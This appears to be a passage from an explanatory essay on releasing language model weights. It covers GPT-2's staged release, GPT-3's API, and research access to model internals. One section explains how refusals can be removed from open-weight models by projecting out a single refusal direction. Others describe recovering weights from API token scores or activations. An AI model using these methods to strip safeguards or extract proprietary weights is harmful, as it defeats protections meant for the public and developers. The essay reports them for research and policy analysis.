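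| 20 August | Large | 774 million | A report on the release and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | XL | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI also gave outside partners early access to the larger versions. By August, four universities and institutes were studying disinformation, extremist propaganda, bias and the detection of machine-written text.

The digital rights group EFF objected in February that OpenAI had published only a list of general risks, with no rigorous assessment. A few journalists had tried the full model before the announcement, but independent researchers could not check OpenAI's claims. OpenAI had compared withholding the model to responsible disclosure, in which security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. EFF replied that no software maker could fix the problem of convincing fake text, and that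 OpenAI had set no date for a full release.

In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know about them. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, countered that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Zhang's argument also works better for fake news than for spam, because spam is a nuisance even to people who recognise it.

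Withholding the weights could work only until others trained a similar model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version (*OpenGPT-2*), which they had trained at Brown University for about $50,000 in cloud computing. A model of the same size and design was public more than two months before OpenAI released GPT-2 XL.

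When OpenAI released GPT-2 XL in November, it reported that readers surveyed by Cornell University had given the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the large version and 6.07 for the medium one. The small gain over the large version made OpenAI more willing to release XL. OpenAI also reported the Middlebury Institute's finding that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of XL's text, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

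By the time it released XL, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. This finding is weak evidence that releasing XL was safe, because OpenAI had previously released only smaller versions to the public. It is also weak evidence that the delay prevented harm, because those smaller versions apparently caused little.

Most of this debate was about the text that people might generate. The summary of OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), lists the benefits as help with prose, poetry and programming, and the analysis of dataset biases. Most of the research on GPT-2's neurons and circuits came later.

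### GPT-3 as a comparison

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights as it had GPT-2's. In June 2020, it offered the model only through an API, an online service that takes in text and returns text. OpenAI (2020) explained that selling access would help pay for its research, that few organisations could run such large models themselves, and that an API would let it cut off customers who misused the model. It had no such control over GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. In September 2020, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

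Outside researchers could apply for access to the GPT-3 API, and tens of thousands did. OpenAI at first accepted very few and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. Those researchers could study what the model wrote, but they could not patch an attention head or read a neuron's output vector. Outsiders have traced circuits in GPT-2 but not in GPT-3, although the two models have nearly the same design.

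GPT-3 differs from GPT-2 in size as well as access. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters, and most university groups could not have run it in 2020 even with the weights. But OpenAI offered much smaller versions through the API. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues found that one of these, ada, has a vector width of 1,024, the same as GPT-2 medium. Ada was probably small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so secrecy explains the lack of outside work on its neurons better than size does.

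Carlini and colleagues worked out ada's width, the length of its final vector, from its token scores, or logits. A model computes its logits by multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix. If the vector has 1,024 numbers, at most 1,024 lists of logits can be linearly independent, however many tokens are in the vocabulary. The team reconstructed full lists from the few scores the API returned, collected more than 1,024 of them, and counted how many were independent.

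OpenAI said in a later post that its approach to deployment helped it measure and reduce misuse better than a more hands-off approach would have. That is the company's own assessment, but the ability to cut off a customer is a real advantage, and nobody has that ability when people run a model on their own machines.

### Which models researchers study

No published count seems to show what share of mechanistic interpretability papers use GPT-2. Two reviews cover parts of the question.

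Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on transformers' syntactic abilities, published up to July 2025. BERT accounted for 30% of the 3,074 results in their database, and GPT-2 and two relatives of BERT for another 32%. The reviewers attribute BERT's lead partly to its early availability. Google published it in full in 2018, and by February 2019 EFF was already describing waves of research based on it. Even with weights available, only 19% of the studies ran causal tests by changing something inside a model.

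In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 papers from the survey by Ferrando and colleagues, recording the largest open-weight model each paper studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Much better open-weight models became available during 2023, but 60.6% of the papers from February 2023 onwards still used models that scored below 40%. The team suspects this was partly because large models are difficult to run. The sample doesn't measure how research is divided between open and closed models, because it excludes papers that studied only closed ones.

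Both reviews suggest that outside researchers need a model's weights to be published before they can study its internals, but that publication does not guarantee they will. Researchers tend to choose models that are small, familiar and well supported by software.

Public weights let researchers check each other's work. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated a study of how models choose between a fact they have learned and a false statement in the prompt. The original code was scattered over several branches, and many scripts needed major changes before they would run. The new team could still repeat the experiments because the weights of GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B were public. It then extended the experiments to Llama 3.1 8B.

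### What each kind of access permits

Researchers with only text can compare a model's answers or ask people to judge them, as in the Cornell survey. Token probabilities allow finer comparisons. BLiMP (Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) is a grammar test that pairs sentences such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, even if it would never generate either one. Graichen and colleagues found that the best model matched or beat people in 7 of 11 grammatical categories. These scores do not show how a model distinguishes the two sentences.

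Testing a mechanism requires activations. Weights add the ability to edit or retrain the model, and to examine a neuron without first choosing texts. A company may publish its final weights and still withhold the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. OpenAI released neither GPT-2's checkpoints nor its complete dataset. The table gives one study for each kind of access:

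| Access | What outsiders can do | A study that needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Compare answers and have people judge them | Cornell's survey of GPT-2's credibility |
| Token probabilities | Compare how likely the model finds two texts | BLiMP's test of grammar |
| Activations, with permission to change them | Train probes and dictionaries, and patch components | Wang and colleagues' name circuit |
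| Weights | Read output vectors, edit facts and fine-tune | Meng and colleagues' fact editing |
| Training checkpoints | See when a mechanism forms, and restart training from that point | Pythia's experiment with pronouns |
| Training data | Check what the model read, how often and when | Pythia's study of memorisation |

*Pythia* (Biderman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of models for research on training. EleutherAI trained them on public data in a recorded order and saved 154 checkpoints of each. To test how the data affect gender bias, Biderman and colleagues went back to a checkpoint near the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining data, and resumed training. The resulting models showed less gender bias on the team's tests. Because the original run was also available, the team could compare models that had been identical up to the change.

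The memorisation study tested whether models were more likely to memorise passages that appeared late in training, and found that a passage's position made little difference. Researchers outside OpenAI could not test this on GPT-2 because they do not know the order of its training data.

#### Tracing behaviour to training data

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, has a chapter on methods for linking a model's behaviour to its training data. One such method, OLMoTrace, searches the training data for long word-for-word matches with a model's answer. It works with the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also publishes their training data and checkpoints. A match shows that the model could have learned the words from that document, but not that the document caused the answer, since the same words might appear in many other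 documents.

TracIn, another method in the survey, estimates how much a training example helped the model with a particular prediction:

influence of z on z′ = sum over t of η_t ∇L(z; w_t) · ∇L(z′; w_t)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the prediction of interest, w_t is the checkpoint at time t and η_t is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Each ∇L is a gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training on z moves the weights by −η_t ∇L(z; w_t), which lowers the loss on z′ if the two gradients point in similar directions. In a hypothetical case with two checkpoints and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient dot products of 3 and −1 give an influence of 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, which means the training example helped on balance.

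The calculation needs both the training example and the checkpoints, so researchers cannot carry it out for the original GPT-2. Replications are a partial substitute. Gokaslan and Cohen also published OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's dataset. A Stanford group trained copies of GPT-2 on it and saved hundreds of checkpoints. Gurnee and colleagues searched five of these copies for universal neurons. Studies of the copies can show how a GPT-2-style model develops, but any claim about the original needs a separate check on its final weights.

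### Neuron descriptions and dictionaries that anyone can download

Even with the weights, a researcher who wants to study one neuron first has to find texts that activate it. Recording every neuron activation in GPT-2 small for 100 million tokens produces about 7.4 terabytes at two bytes per number. Keeping only the 20 best passages for each neuron, at 64 tokens per passage, reduces this to about 190 megabytes. One group can record the activations and publish the small file for everyone else.

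In 2023, OpenAI published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Because both the descriptions and the model's weights were public, outside researchers could check the work, and Huang and colleagues showed that even the best descriptions failed on new sentences.

Neuronpedia, the online catalogue of features, puts such data on web pages. A visitor can look up a feature in GPT-2 small and see its automatic label, the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, without writing code. The label for the "keys" feature in the audit of GPT-2 small's mistakes came from Neuronpedia.

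Dictionaries cost more to produce. Ameisen and colleagues estimated training times that, at $3 an hour, come to about $630 for a cross-layer transcoder on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and $11,500 for one on the 9-billion-parameter version. A group that can download a suitable dictionary avoids this expense.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, aTset of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind says it stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce them, far more than most universities could handle. Qwen-Scope is a similar collection for Alibaba's Qwen models. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of transcoders with neurons relied on public dictionaries of this kind.

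In 2025, Anthropic released open tools for producing attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia added a page where visitors can enter a prompt and explore its graph. The tools work only on open-weight models with suitable transcoders, so outsiders still cannot apply Anthropic's method to Claude.

Shared sparse autoencoders make studies easier to compare, but an error in one can affect every study that uses it. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same activations can share fewer than half their features. If ten groups download the same autoencoder and find the same feature, their results are not independent confirmations. Looking for the feature in a separately trained autoencoder would be a better check.

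### The costs of publishing weights

When most methods are developed on the same few models, they may work partly because of quirks in those models. *MIB* includes GPT-2 small because researchers have studied it extensively, but warns that it may rely on different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. The benchmark also includes Qwen-2.5 0.5B, which performs well for its size but had been studied little.

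The harms to society come from losing control of the weights. A company can close an API account, but it cannot delete copies of a model from other people's computers. Even a company that plans a gradual release can lose control early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as an online service.

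#### Removing refusals with an interpretability method

Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. The usual way is fine-tuning, but interpretability research has supplied a cheaper one. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on harmful and harmless requests, and subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They scaled this difference to length 1 to obtain a direction r, then changed every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

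W_new = W − W r rᵀ

After the change, no layer can write along the direction r. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, while their other abilities changed little. The method worked on 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters and needs no further training.

The same result is useful to developers because it shows that refusal training can depend on one easily removed direction. A company that controls its model can respond by strengthening the safeguards for all its customers, but a developer that has published weights can only release a better version and hope that people stop using the old one.

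#### The dispute in 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk. This came much closer to the assessment EFF had asked for in 2019, although OpenAI was still judging its own model.

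By September 2026, the leading open-weight models included Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to the technology site SiliconANGLE. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August. The Hindustan Times reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted the United States to lower barriers to open models.

The arguments on both sides have changed little since 2019, but the models have become far more capable. Supporters of release say that it lets outsiders check a company's claims and build on its work, and that withholding one model achieves little when a similar one is available elsewhere. Opponents reply that a company cannot undo a release if it later discovers a dangerous ability, and that safeguards offer little protection once someone can edit them out.

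GPT-2's release is good evidence that releasing models benefits research, but not that releasing today's most capable models would be safe. A model that can help with hacking creates risks that GPT-2, which could write semi-coherent news articles, did not.

The benefits and risks of releasing weights also grow at different rates as models get larger. Releasing GPT-2 small gave thousands of people a model whose internals they could study on a laptop. Far fewer researchers can study a model with a trillion parameters, and most of the papers that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined used much weaker models than they could have. The risk of misuse tends to rise with a model's ability, and a criminal can run a model without understanding how it works. But small models cannot replace large ones in research if some mechanisms appear only in large ones. That possibility is a reason to give researchers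 access to the internals of large models without giving everyone the weights.

### Access to internals without a public release

#### Hosted models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built alongside the nnsight library, lets researchers experiment on large models that run on a shared server. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher writes an experiment in nnsight and marks which values to save.
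2. The library turns the code into a graph of operations, with links showing where each one reads from or writes to the model.
3. The server runs the model with these operations inserted.
4. It sends back only the values that the researcher marked.

In one example, three lines of code set three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to an activation of 10, and the model then completes "The truth is the" with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". The same approach lets a researcher experiment on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model without owning the machines to run it. Several people can share one copy, which spreads the cost.

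NDIF lets researchers study models too large for their own hardware, but it hosts only models whose weights are already public. A company could run a similar service for a closed model, but unrestricted access to activations would reveal the weights. For example, an attention head in GPT-2 small computes its value vector as x W_V + b, where x is the head's input. Each column of W_V has 768 unknown weights, plus one bias, so recording x and the value vector at 769 suitable token positions gives enough equations to solve for all of them exactly. The largest version of GPT-3 uses vectors of 12,288 numbers, so about 12,300 tokens would be enough.

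Even token scores can reveal some of a model's weights. Carlini and colleagues used them to recover the whole unembedding matrix of OpenAI's ada model, up to a change of axes, for less than $20. OpenAI restricted its API after they reported the problem. A company that hosts a closed model would therefore have to limit what leaves the server. For example, it might return a probe's accuracy or the effect of a patch, but not the activations. Researchers could still test many specific hypotheses, though free exploration would be harder.

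#### Structured access for auditors

Under structured access, a company gives selected outsiders more access to a model than ordinary customers get, but keeps control of it. OpenAI's 2019 partnerships were an early version of this. OpenAI chose the partners, and their findings influenced its decision to release GPT-2 XL.

This creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor who reports unwelcome results may not be invited back. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board, instead of the company, choose who gets early access during a staged release. This would make auditors more independent, but the board would also need the power to decide what they can examine, because an auditor who receives only the model's text output has the same blind spots as any customer.

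#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had pledged to do the same.

It is unclear whether these evaluators will see internals. Working inside a company could make this easier, because the weights would not have to leave its servers and the evaluators could ask staff how the tools work. But an evaluator working at Anthropic might still be allowed only to send prompts to Claude and read internal reports. To study mechanisms, evaluators would need permission to run their own code on the model, record and change activations, and use the company's dictionaries. Checkpoints and training data would help them find out where a problem came from.

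Embedded evaluators would also need the right to publish. Only a few people could check their analysis of Claude, whereas hundreds of researchers can rerun an analysis of GPT-2 and disagree about it. One practical test of the arrangement is whether an evaluator could repeat Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with Texas and California on a current model and report a failure without the company's approval.
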